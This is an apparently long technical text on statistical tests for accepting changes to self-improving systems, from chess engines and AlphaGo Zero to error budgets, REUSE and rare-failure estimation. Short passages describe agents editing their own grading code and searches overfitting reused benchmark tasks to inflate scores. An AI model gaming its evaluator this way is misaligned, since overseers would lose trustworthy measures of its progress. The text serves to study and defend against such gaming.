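| Simplification, 4 May | Short | −1.75 and 0.25 | 364,768 | Passed |
| | Long | −1.75 and 0.25 | 146,382 | Passed |
| Parameters, 10 May | Very long | 0 and 2 | 78,172 | Passed |
| | Very long | 0.5 and 2.5 | 44,360 | Passed |

In its first test, the May parameter change won only 313 more games than it lost, a score of 50.2%. Its two tests took 122,532 games in all. The same number of coding-agent runs, at $2 each, would cost about $245,000.

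The simplification lost 135 more games than it won at short thinking times, but it passed because the test checked only whether the shorter code was appreciably weaker. The developers were willing to risk a small loss of strength for simpler code.

Both parameter changes did worse at short thinking times. The February version failed its check at those times, and a separate test measured the May version at −1.5 ± 1.5 ordinary Elo points. The developers adopted both changes anyway because of the gain in long games.

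Requiring two passes makes false acceptance rare. A change with no effect passes a test between effects of 0 and 2 units about 5% of the time, and a test between 0.5 and 2.5 units about 1.2% of the time. It therefore passes both about once in 1,700 attempts. A change with a true effect of two units passes both about 77% of the time, and a change with an effect of one unit does so about 9% of the time.

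### The AlphaGo Zero gate

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used a much cruder test. The program learned from games that its best network so far had played against itself. After every 1,000 training steps, the new version of the network played 400 games against the best one. If the new version won more than 55% of them, it became the best network and generated the next training games.

The new version therefore needed at least 221 wins. An equally good player gets that many about 2% of the time. The chance is about 10% for a player with a true win rate of 52%, 48% for one at 55%, and 98% for one at 60%. The gate rarely accepted a useless update, but it also rejected most small improvements.

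A sequential test could have made this decision with fewer games. Wald's test between win rates of 50% and 60%, with error probabilities of 2%, takes about 185 games on average if the true rate is either 50% or 60%, and about 370 even if it is 55%. But the saving would have mattered little, because the 400-game test added less than 2% to the 25,000 games the best network played against itself in each iteration.

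DeepMind soon abandoned the gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess and shogi. AlphaZero continually updates a single network and always uses the latest version to generate the next games, whether or not that version is better than the one before.

AlphaZero, which accepted each update without testing it first, won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. A program can evidently reach a very high level without confirming its individual updates. The match doesn't show whether removing the test helped, because AlphaZero differed in other ways. For example, it did not use the symmetry of the Go board to generate extra training data, and it used 5,000 specialized processors to produce its training games.

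## Testing many generations on the same tasks

A test with a 5% error level accepts up to one useless candidate in 20, so a system that tests 100 useless candidates may adopt five on average. The chance of adopting at least one is then 99.4%. If one candidate in 20 is a real improvement and the test detects 80% of those, 100 tests yield about four real improvements and nearly five false acceptances.

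To prevent this, the developer can set an *error budget*, a total permitted probability of false acceptance, and divide it among the tests. If there will be exactly 100 tests, each can have a hundredth of the budget. For a series with no planned end, test number k can have

$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}=\delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right).$$

Each term's second part cancels the next term's first part, so the levels add up to at most δ, however many terms there are.

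The levels fall quickly, but the number of tasks a test needs grows only logarithmically as its level falls. The table assumes a total budget of 5%, a disagreement rate of 0.1 and an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. Both systems attempt every task.

| Test | Error level | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| A single test, no series | 5% | 6,200 |
| 1st in the series | 2.5% | 7,900 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 17,300 |
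| 100th | 0.0005% | 27,700 |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 38,000 |

Every tenfold increase in k adds about 10,000 tasks. The thousandth test therefore costs about five times as much as the first.

Later tests need more tasks, though. Suppose every test uses 500 tasks, the disagreement rate is 0.12, and a candidate is truly 5 points better. That candidate would pass an ordinary 5% test about 95% of the time, but it would pass only about 40% of the time as the tenth candidate in the series and about 10% as the hundredth.

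### Statistical Gödel machines

A *statistical Gödel machine* applies an error budget to self-modification. It accepts a change only if the change passes a statistical test at level α_k, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof that the change is worthwhile. With probability at least 1 − δ, the statistical version never accepts a change that fails to improve the measured objective.

To prove this, fix everything that happened before test k. That history determines the current system, the candidate and α_k. If the candidate is no better, new evidence lets it pass with probability at most α_k. If it is better, accepting it is not an error. Either way, the chance of a false acceptance at test k is at most α_k. Averaging over histories and adding up the tests gives

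$$P(\text{any false acceptance})\;\le\;\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k]\;\le\;\delta.$$

The candidates may depend on earlier results in any way, provided each test uses new evidence. The machine can also screen candidates on a few tasks first. This uses none of the budget, because a candidate can only be adopted after a separate confirmation test.

The guarantee holds only if the machine cannot change its evaluator. An agent that can edit its own grading code could raise its score without improving, and the test would not detect this under any error budget. The objective must also stay the same, because if the definition of "better" changes between generations, a series of real improvements can lead back to the original system.

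Some developers change the evaluator on purpose. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a code reviewer alongside the agent that writes the code, and uses the reviewer's grades to guide the search. The resulting coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks on the benchmark DeepSWE, against 75.0% for a version with a fixed evaluator, so changing the evaluator may help the search. But a guarantee under one reviewer doesn't carry over to the next, and Iacob and colleagues needed held-out tasks to compare the final agents.

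A test of the statistical Gödel machine used a small numerical problem, calculating 36 integrals with known exact values. Each modification changed the number of intervals the program used for its approximation. A task counted as solved if the error was at most 10⁻³. The test simulated 2,000 series of modifications under each rule.

| Rule | Series with a false acceptance | Final share of tasks solved | Paired evaluations per series |
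|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a 5% test each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test within the error budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation prevented the false acceptances here, but the error budget added no further benefit, since an ordinary 5% test did equally well with slightly fewer evaluations. Screening alone achieved most of the gain. With a stricter tolerance of 10⁻⁴, screening alone made no false acceptances in 2,000 series and reached the same final score as the other two testing rules, using less than a third of the budgeted rule's evaluations.

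In a second simulation, with 40 proposals per series, the budget did reduce the share of series with a false acceptance, from 3.4–4.0% with 5% tests to 0.15–0.20%. The rate with 5% tests was low because only some proposals were useless, most of those failed screening, and the test was stricter than its nominal level. Almost all the false acceptances that the budget prevented were of changes that had no effect and so did no harm. The budget also blocked good changes. When the larger improvements in the simulation were modest, the machine accepted 0.3 real improvements per series instead of 1.3.

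Part of that loss came from capping each test at 512 observations. The designers prove that with such a cap, pass/fail evidence and a budget of this kind, the machine will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever and improvements never run out. The proof gives no useful bound on that number, but it is another reason to allow more observations in later tests.

They also did one short run with a real neural network, an image classifier trained on ImageNet-100, a set of images in 100 categories. In the first round, they trained three copies further at different learning rates and chose the one that did best on a separate development set as the candidate. The confirmation test compared the candidate with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the parent on 954, so the machine adopted the candidate.

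The second round started from the adopted network. The best new candidate was 0.43 points ahead on the development set, but in confirmation it won 401 disagreements and lost 405, so the machine kept the current network. In a final check on 12,804 other images, the rejected candidate was ahead by five images, or 0.04 points. An ordinary 5% test would have led to the same two decisions.

For the image classifier, the two confirmations took about a minute in total, compared with four hours of training. At $2 a run, a coding agent's developer would pay $200,000 for two tests of this size.

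An earlier account of the machine labeled several other learning results as accepted improvements. The designers no longer count two of these gains as confirmed, because their plotted lower limits were below zero.

### How reused tasks leak into the search

The ImageNet-100 run drew new random images for every test, but always from the same pool, so each test is valid for accuracy on that pool but does not show that the network is better on images outside it. The problem is worse for a benchmark of 500 tasks, since a developer will usually run every candidate on all 500.

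An extreme example shows how information about the tasks can leak into the search. Suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions. An agent that knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 sheets of random answers and learns only whether each scored above half. It keeps the 500 or so that did, and answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet is right on about 51.8% of these questions by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages into a final sheet that scores about 79%. The agent would still be right only half the time on new questions.

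An error budget doesn't prevent this. A score of 79% is 13 standard errors above chance, and the thousandth test in the table requires only about 5.3. The level α_k limits the error for a candidate chosen without knowledge of the test questions, but the final sheet was built from 1,000 answers about those questions.

Blum and Hardt described this attack on public leaderboards in 2015. An agent can carry it out unintentionally by keeping whichever edits score well on the same 500 tasks, since some of them will help only on those tasks. This goes beyond the best-of-many bias within a single round, because later proposals build on the results of earlier ones.

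Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the best one so far by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so most random sheets would reveal almost nothing. In the same year, Dwork and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, which compares a result on the analyst's own data with the result on protected data. If the two are close, the analyst gets back the result on their own data. Otherwise, they get the protected result with random noise added, which uses up part of a limited allowance.

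### REUSE

REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), a procedure published in September 2026, keeps the information that leaks from the evaluation tasks to the search small enough to count. The search receives only the identity of the candidate that REUSE accepted, if any, and never a score on those tasks.

Suppose each round has one candidate. After two rounds, there are four possible histories of decisions: accept–accept, accept–reject, reject–accept and reject–reject. The search receives no other information that depends on the evaluation tasks, so each history determines the current system and the next candidate. In principle, someone could therefore list all four possible third-round comparisons before looking at any task. An error budget that covers all four also covers the one that is actually made.

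With K candidates per round, the number of histories before round t that contain p acceptances is

$$\binom{t-1}{p}K^p.$$

REUSE divides its budget among every round, number of acceptances, history and candidate. Each comparison gets the level

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\delta}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

Half of this goes to a sign test, and the rest to a lower limit on the size of the gain. With n tasks and disagreement rate d, the smallest gain that the sign test can reliably detect is about

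$$\sqrt{\frac{2dL}{n}},\qquad L=\log\frac{2}{\delta_{t,p}}.$$

This is Sun and colleagues' formula for a single test, except that the error level now depends on the history. For δ = 0.05, d = 0.1 and eight candidates per round, it gives these values.

| Stage of the search | L | Smallest gain, 10,000 tasks | Smallest gain, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 7.2 | 1.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Round 200, nothing accepted yet | 17.1 | 1.8 points | 8.3 points |
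| Round 200, ten changes accepted | 79.6 | 4.0 points | Impossible |

Rejections raise the required gain only a little, because a long series of them is a single history. Acceptances raise it much more, because they could have come in any earlier round and from any of the eight candidates. On 500 tasks, the required gain after ten acceptances would exceed the disagreement rate d = 0.1, so no candidate with that rate could achieve it.

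### What REUSE did in practice

The designers tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset about forest land. A classifier used elevation, soil type and other measurements to predict whether a patch of land had one particular kind of tree cover. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, proposed eight candidate changes to the classifier's settings in each of 200 rounds. The designers ran 30 searches for each combination of rule and evaluation set size, and judged every accepted change on 50,000 examples that no search could use.

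| Rule | False / all acceptances, 2,000 examples | True gain | False / all acceptances, 10,000 examples | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest scorer | 75 / 390 | 7.0 points | 71 / 426 | 7.2 points |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 / 193 | 6.5 points | 3 / 243 | 7.2 points |
| 5% budget split over all 1,600 tests | 0 / 38 | 2.4 points | 0 / 194 | 6.9 points |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.0 points | 0 / 177 | 7.2 points |

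REUSE made no false acceptances and ended with as large a gain as any other rule, within the noise. With 2,000 examples, it has a large advantage over the evenly split budget, but most of this seems to come from how it searched. Every rule's search had access to scores on a separate development set of 20,000 examples. REUSE used that set to build up improvements in a draft, and submitted the draft to the protected test only when it was clearly ahead. In a follow-up with ten new searches, it used the protected test about four times per search.

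When the designers instead tested a candidate on the protected set in every round, without drafts, REUSE accepted 1.0 change per search with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, while the evenly split budget accepted 1.3 and 6.5. Counting histories is therefore more cautious when the search is otherwise similar, and a developer who uses it also needs a good supply of unprotected tasks.

Splitting the budget evenly also produced no false acceptances, although it has no guarantee against leaks. Even accepting the highest scorer overstated the final gain by only 0.4 points with 2,000 examples and by less with 10,000. Leakage was mild in this experiment, as it has often been elsewhere. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined over a hundred Kaggle machine learning competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the reused test sets. Covertype is also an easy case for the simplest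 rule, because none of the harmful changes it accepted lowered the score by more than 0.9 points.

REUSE also estimates a lower limit on total progress in two ways. With 2,000 examples and a true gain of 7.0 points, adding up the separate limits for each accepted change gave 0.9 points on average, while comparing the final system directly with the first gave 3.1. The sum is lower because each separate limit subtracts its own allowance for luck, whereas the direct comparison subtracts only one. A developer who wants to measure total progress should therefore compare the final system directly with the first.

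### Why the threshold has to rise

The designers argue that part of this growing strictness is unavoidable. They consider rules that accept a candidate when its measured lead exceeds √(2L) standard errors.

Suppose first that the search proposes N useless candidates whose scores vary independently. The highest-scoring one will appear about √(2 log N) standard errors better than the current system. The rule will probably accept one of them unless L is at least about log N.

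The search can also exploit the tasks by using the rule's acceptances. Suppose it makes many tiny random variations, each helping on some tasks and hurting equally on others. It combines each variation with a tiny real improvement, chosen so that the rule accepts the candidate only if the variation happens to raise the score on these tasks by, say, three standard errors. Each acceptance is correct, since the candidate is truly better, but it also reveals a variation that scores well on these tasks by chance.

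After P acceptances, the search applies all P lucky variations a second time, which brings no real improvement. Their leads add up to 3P, but the standard error of the sum grows only as √P. The final candidate therefore appears 3√P standard errors better, or about 9.5 with ten acceptances.

For the test to resist such a search, L has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of acceptances, or more exactly, about as fast as P log(Kt/P). This roughly matches the history-dependent growth in REUSE. The proof covers rules with thresholds of this form and scores that are not simply pass or fail, so it doesn't rule out a better method for pass/fail tasks. It also assumes a search designed to defeat the test, and a much lower threshold may be enough for a search that isn't.

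### Limiting the versions a system can reach

Another way to reuse tasks safely is to restrict what the system can become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) take this approach in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They consider the set of all predictors that a self-modifying learner could reach under its own rules, and measure the set's flexibility by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way.

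Polynomials of degree up to 5 can label any six different points in every possible way, so the VC dimension of a learner that uses them to separate two classes of numbers is 6. If the learner may keep raising the degree whenever that improves the fit, the set of polynomials it can reach has unlimited VC dimension. Wang and colleagues prove that some fixed number of examples is enough for every possible data distribution if and only if the whole reachable set has finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough, because many simple versions can together form a very flexible set.

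They propose accepting a change only if it passes two checks. The new version must belong to a set that the developer fixed before looking at the validation examples, with VC dimension at most K. It must also reduce the validation error by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a chosen margin and ε is on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of *every* version in the set is within ε of its true error. The developer can therefore reuse the examples any number of times, even if the search uses all the scores. Each accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ, so the number of accepted changes is also limited. If the error starts at 50%, the best reachable version has an error of 30%, and τ is one percentage point, the learner can accept at most 20 changes.

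The drawback is that the test is demanding. With K = 100 and 10,000 examples, ε is about 10 points, ignoring constants, so a candidate would have to lead by more than 20 points.

An agent that rewrites its prompt or code could choose from 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 characters, given an alphabet of 100 symbols. An error budget that covered every comparison between two of them would need L to be about 9,200. On 10,000 tasks with a disagreement rate of 0.1, a candidate that won all 1,000 disagreements would reach only 693. Counting the decisions a search could receive, instead of the versions it could write, gives a far smaller number, which is why L in REUSE was only 80 after 200 rounds and ten acceptances.

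Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise much better than these worst-case bounds suggest. A self-modifying system with an unlimited reachable set lacks a generalisation guarantee that holds for every distribution, but it may still improve on new tasks. Their guarantee also fails if the agent can alter the acceptance rule. They suggest requiring any change to the rule to preserve the limit on the reachable set, but they don't claim to have fully solved the problem of how to check the rule itself.

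### Fresh tasks or reused ones

Fresh tasks give the simplest guarantee, and the search can use every past score. The developer can also use tests that stop early, such as the betting test in PACE, without worrying about what earlier candidates revealed. The drawback is that this approach requires many tasks.

Suppose a developer plans 100 tests with one candidate each, expects ten acceptances, and wants to detect a one-point gain in every test, with d = 0.1 and a total error of 5%. If each test uses fresh tasks, L = log(1/α_k), and the approximate formula 2dL/Δ² gives a total of about 2.1 million tasks for the series. With REUSE, a single set of about 96,000 tasks is enough for the whole series.

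Reusing tasks reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the number of runs. Each test on fresh tasks requires running both systems, which takes about 4.1 million runs over the whole series. A reused set has to be large enough for the last and strictest test, and every candidate has to attempt all of it. That takes about 9.7 million runs, even if the developer stores the current system's results. On these figures, reuse is cheaper only if preparing a task costs more than about three runs.

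Reusing tasks doesn't save money when testing chess engines, since every new game is a fresh test. Reuse is far cheaper for the 32-hour tasks that cost more than $20,000 each to prepare, although preparing 96,000 of them would still be prohibitively expensive.

A developer can also combine the two by replacing the evaluation tasks from time to time. The developer has not yet learned anything from the new tasks, so the count of histories starts again, although the new set still needs its own share of the error budget. In the earlier example with 10,000 tasks, replacing them after ten acceptances and reserving half of the error budget for the new set would lower the smallest detectable gain from 4.0 points to about 1.3.

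## How the cost grows as gains shrink and failures become rare

An error budget makes each test in a long series somewhat more expensive, but the size of the steps matters far more. Suppose a system improves by a total of G through m equal steps, and the developer confirms every one. Each step gains G/m. The runs needed for one confirmation grow with the inverse square of the gain, so each step takes m² times as many runs as a single step of size G. With m steps, constant noise and a constant error level, the total is at least

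$$m\cdot\frac{8\sigma^2}{(G/m)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;=\;\frac{m^3}{G^2}\cdot 8\sigma^2\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}.$$

The table applies this to a total gain of 10 points, with success rates near 50%, δ = 0.05 for each test and a cost of $2 per run.

| Steps | Gain per step | Runs per step | Total runs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 424 | 424 | $850 |
| 2 | 5 points | 1,700 | 3,400 | $6,800 |
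| 5 | 2 points | 10,600 | 53,000 | $106,000 |
| 10 | 1 point | 42,400 | 424,000 | $850,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 point | 4.2 million | 424 million | $850 million |

Confirming ten small steps therefore takes 1,000 times as many samples as confirming one large step. If the 5% error limit applies to the whole series, each of the ten tests has a limit of 0.5%, and the factor rises to about 2,100. These figures exclude the samples used on candidates that the developer tests and rejects.

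A given gain takes the fewest runs to confirm when it is divided into equal steps. Two steps of 5 points take 3,400 runs in total, but steps of 9 points and 1 point take about 42,900, nearly all of them for the smaller step.

Running both systems on the same tasks reduces all these totals by the same factor if the disagreement rate is fixed. In a deterministic program, where the disagreement rate can shrink along with the gain, the total grows as m² instead of m³.

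### When each gain is smaller than the last

Developers often find the large improvements first. Suppose the first change gains 5 points and each later one gains 80% as much as the one before. The gains then add up to 25 points at most, and each confirmation takes 1/0.8² ≈ 1.56 times as many runs as the previous one.

| Generation | Gain | Total gain so far | Runs for this test | Total runs so far |
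|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 16.8 points | 10,100 | 25,100 |
| 10 | 0.67 points | 22.3 points | 94,000 | 259,000 |
| 20 | 0.07 points | 24.7 points | 8.2 million | 22.7 million |

The first ten generations gain 22.3 points and take about 259,000 runs, while the next ten gain only 2.4 points and take over 22 million. With a hundred times as many runs per test, the developer can confirm gains as small as a tenth of the previous minimum, but the gains per generation shrink by that much in about ten generations.

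### Testing changes together

A developer can avoid many of these runs by testing several changes as a bundle. If their effects add up, ten changes that each gain one point should together gain about ten, and confirming that gain takes 424 runs instead of the 424,000 needed to test each change separately.

A successful bundle may still contain harmful changes. If nine changes gain 1.5 points each and the tenth loses 3.5, the bundle gains 10 points and easily passes. The developer keeps the harmful change without learning that removing it would raise the score further. Bundling also works only if most of the changes are good. If only one proposal in 20 is an improvement, a bundle of unscreened proposals will usually contain no improvements, and one very harmful change can make a bundle fail even when it does contain one.

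If the changes can be switched on and off separately, the developer can estimate the effect of each by randomly switching every change on or off in each run. Statisticians call this a factorial experiment. About half the runs include any given change and the rest don't, so the same runs can test all ten changes. By the standard sample-size formula, 62,000 runs are enough to give each one-point change an 80% chance of detection, while ten separate experiments would need 620,000. Each result is the change's average effect over many combinations of the others. The method fails when one change edits code that an earlier change created, as often happens in a self-modifying agent, because the later change can't run without the earlier one.

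The developer could also skip the intermediate tests and compare only the first and last versions. For a total gain of 10 points, this takes 424 runs, however many generations lie between them. This shows whether the whole process helped, but it can't distinguish a system that rose steadily by 10 points from one that rose by 15 and then lost 5. In the second case, an intermediate version is better than the one the developer is about to deploy.

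### Scores near the maximum

As a score approaches 100%, the remaining gains get smaller, but the noise in pass/fail results shrinks too. Suppose the current system fails with probability u and the candidate fails half as often. The gap is u/2, and the variance of a single run's result is at most about u. In the formula 8σ²/Δ², one factor of u cancels, so the number of runs grows as 1/u instead of 1/u². With the exact KL divergence for rare failures, the bound at δ = 0.05 is about 50/u runs for the two systems together.

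If the current system fails 1% of the time, confirming that the candidate has halved that rate takes at least 5,000 runs. Confirming the same gain of half a percentage point would take about 170,000 runs if the systems succeeded about half the time.

The saving depends on accurate grading. Suppose the true failure rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, but the grader randomly reverses 1% of the results. Most recorded failures are then grading mistakes, and the bound rises from 50,000 runs to about 750,000.

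*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for accepting changes when an agent rewrites its *harness*, the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Such an agent usually proposes changes in response to tasks it failed, and a change that fixes those failures may make the agent fail tasks it used to solve.

The first rule therefore accepts a candidate only if its gains on previously failed tasks add enough to the overall score and its average change on previously successful tasks, whether up or down, stays below a limit. To be safe, the rule counts the whole permitted change as a loss. Suppose the limit is 5 points and the current agent succeeds on 96% of pass/fail tasks. The largest permitted loss is then 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points overall, but only 4 points remain to be gained, so the rule can't accept any candidate,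 even a perfect one. A second rule avoids this problem by subtracting the measured losses plus a margin for error.

Cai and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any acceptance procedure. Let u now be the gap between the current agent's average score and the maximum, and let Z be the share of its outputs that a failure detector flags. Z can be larger than u because a flagged output may still earn credit. In their hard case, the current agent loses credit only on one kind of task, which makes up a share Z of all tasks, and it loses credit on those tasks with probability u/Z. The candidate either loses credit half as often, which raises its overall score by u/2, or one and a half times as often, which lowers it by u/2.

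Suppose a procedure accepts a candidate that is no better at most one time in eight, and accepts the better candidate here at least half the time. It may choose its tasks and stop whenever it likes. When u is at most Z/2, the average number of candidate runs it needs in the bad world is still at least

$$\frac{Z}{10\,u}.$$

For Z = 0.2 and u = 0.01, this minimum is 2 runs. The constant is so small that the theorem is useful only for showing that the minimum doubles each time the remaining distance halves. Applying the change-of-measure inequality directly to the same two worlds, with both error probabilities at 5%, gives a minimum of about 79 runs. This is still small because the procedure can concentrate on the relevant tasks, where the candidate's failure rate is either 2.5% or 7.5%.

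The guarantee for the second rule requires far more runs. Cai and colleagues show that on the order of 1/u² tasks are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if each agent attempts every task on the order of 1/u² times, which gives order 1/u⁴ runs in total. Much of the difference arises because the rule's error margins allow for the largest possible noise, even though scores near the maximum vary little. They note that in the hard case, margins based on the actual variance need only order Z/u runs on the relevant tasks.

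Their experiment on DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems, shows how a small test can stall an agent that is producing useful changes. An agent based on GPT-5.4 mini generated 288 modifications, 96 by each of three methods. The target was a gain on previously failed tasks worth at least 5 points overall, with an average change of at most 50 points on previously solved tasks. In an audit with three runs of each of 56 tasks, 95 modifications met the target (37, 25 and 33 for the three methods). The acceptance test, which used 48 other tasks, accepted only 2 of the 288, both of which had met the target in the audit.

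One rejected modification succeeded on seven of the 48 tasks where the current agent had failed. This was a gain of 14.6 points, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8 points, below the required 5. In the audit, the modification succeeded in 53% of its attempts, compared with 33% for the current agent. After allowing for chance and for having picked three promising candidates, Cai and colleagues could still conclude that it was at least 5.5 points better on the audit tasks.

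The other audit figures are less certain. The estimated gain on failed tasks can have a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so some of the 95 modifications probably reached 5 points by luck. Meeting the target also doesn't guarantee an overall improvement, because results on previously solved tasks can change by up to 50 points, and a loss there could outweigh the gain.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

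A system with a high average score may still have a rare and serious failure. If it fails with probability u, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$u\;\approx\;\frac{\log 20}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

Five hundred runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. Ruling out a rate of one in ten thousand takes 30,000 runs without a failure. Ruling out a rate of one in a hundred million takes 300 million runs, which would cost $600 million at $2 a run.

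To find out whether a candidate fails *less often* than the current system, the developer needs to see some failures, or to see far fewer than expected. Suppose the developer knows that the current system's failure rate is u, and the candidate's true rate is u/2. In the nearest reversed world, the candidate's rate is just above u. For small u, each run of the candidate gives on average

$$\frac u2\log\frac12+\frac u2\;\approx\;0.153\,u$$

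of evidence against that world. Dividing log(1/(2.4δ)) = 2.12 by this gives at least about 14/u runs. That is 1,400 runs if the current rate is 1%, and 140,000 if it is one in ten thousand. In either case, the candidate would fail about seven times, where the current system would have failed 14 times. If the current system's rate is unknown as well, the bound is again 50/u for both systems together.

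Detecting a deterioration takes fewer runs. If the candidate fails twice as often as a current system with known failure rate u, the bound is about 5.5/u runs, because the extra failures provide evidence.

Each further halving of the failure rate takes twice as many runs to confirm as the one before. Confirming seven halvings in a row, from a failure rate of 1% to about 0.008%, takes at least 175,000 runs, even if the developer knows each predecessor's rate exactly. Confirming only that the last version fails less often than the first takes at least about 220 runs. A test that short can't distinguish 0.008% from 0.1%, so the developer can't tell from it whether the later changes reduced the failure rate at all.

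### Estimating rare behavior with fewer runs

Running a system n times reveals almost nothing about how often it fails if failures are much rarer than one in n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that the count will nearly always be zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Researchers have therefore developed methods that use more information than whether each run failed.

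One approach is *importance sampling*. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activations to create a similar but less safe version, then samples from that version because its harmful outputs are common. To correct for the oversampling of harm, it weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand for a given query. The estimate can be far too low if the original model sometimes fails in a way that the altered model hardly ever does, because the samples will probably miss that failure.

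Another approach breaks a rare event into less rare stages. If one input in ten reaches some score, one in ten of those reaches a higher score, and so on for six stages, the final probability is 10⁻⁶, but each stage needs only a modest number of samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this to events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where the event is one particular token becoming the model's top choice. The model's internal scores show how close an input came to producing that token. For a failure such as deleting the wrong files after an hour of work, a developer would first need a comparable measure of how close a run came to failing.

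*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from small tests to large deployments. The paper estimates each query's probability p of producing an undesired output, even if the query usually doesn't, and converts p to the score −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The paper therefore fits a line to the ten highest-scoring queries and extends it to predict p for the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

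When the method used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, 86% of its predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes and models in the main comparison. The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the tail already has its final shape among the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to which queries are in the test.

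A developer can use an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten to learn that a serious failure is likely at large scale, but not to show that a candidate has halved the failure rate. All these methods also require developers to define the failure in advance, so they can't measure a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Tests of "no worse than"

A developer may accept a change that makes the system cheaper or simpler even if it brings no gain. The developer then only has to show that the candidate is not worse by more than a fixed margin. Medical statisticians call this a *non-inferiority* test, and Stockfish uses one for simplifications. With a margin of one point, 62,000 runs give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing. A candidate that is one point worse passes 5% of the time, and one half a point worse passes about a third of the time.

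Such a test can pass a candidate because the test is poor. *Through the looking glass*, an article on medical trials, explains that a trial that can't distinguish effective from ineffective treatments will probably fail to show an improvement, but may well show "no difference." European regulators suggest adding a placebo group where possible, to check that the trial can detect a difference. An AI developer could similarly include a deliberately weakened version of the system. If the weakened version also passes, the tasks are too easy or the grader is too lenient.

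A narrower margin gives more protection but needs more data. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of drug trials, notes that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

Small permitted losses can also add up over repeated tests. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next trial. Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*.

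*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for updates to medical prediction models. It measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the model identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it improved one and worsened the other by no more than 5 points. The simulated manufacturer kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each update was acceptable under this definition, but two in a row lowered both measures.

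When the approval rule compared each proposal only with the latest approved model, it approved about nine updates over 200 time points. Specificity fell from 78.7% to 71.9%, and sensitivity from 78.8% to 71.5%. When the rule compared each proposal with every previously approved model, it approved about one update, and both measures ended near 78%.

Comparing candidates with a fixed earlier version also takes fewer runs. Suppose a developer expects 20 approvals and will tolerate a total decline of one point. If each test compares a candidate with its immediate predecessor, the margin can be only 0.05 points, and the total number of runs again grows as m³/G². The textbook recipe then requires about 500 million runs. Comparing every candidate with the original system allows a one-point margin in every test and requires 1.24 million runs.

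However, a system compared only with the first model can lose all its later gains and still pass. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the first model scored 69.7% on both measures. The proposals improved for a while and then alternately declined and recovered. Comparing them with the first model alone led to a final score of about 75%, while comparing them with the latest model or with all earlier ones led to about 80%.

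China's medical device regulator uses a fixed reference differently. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, an update based on new training data counts as minor unless its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Minor updates need no new registration, so the reference stays the same, and small losses eventually become detectable if they keep accumulating. But on a small test set, even a sizable decline may not be statistically significant, so the update would still count as minor.

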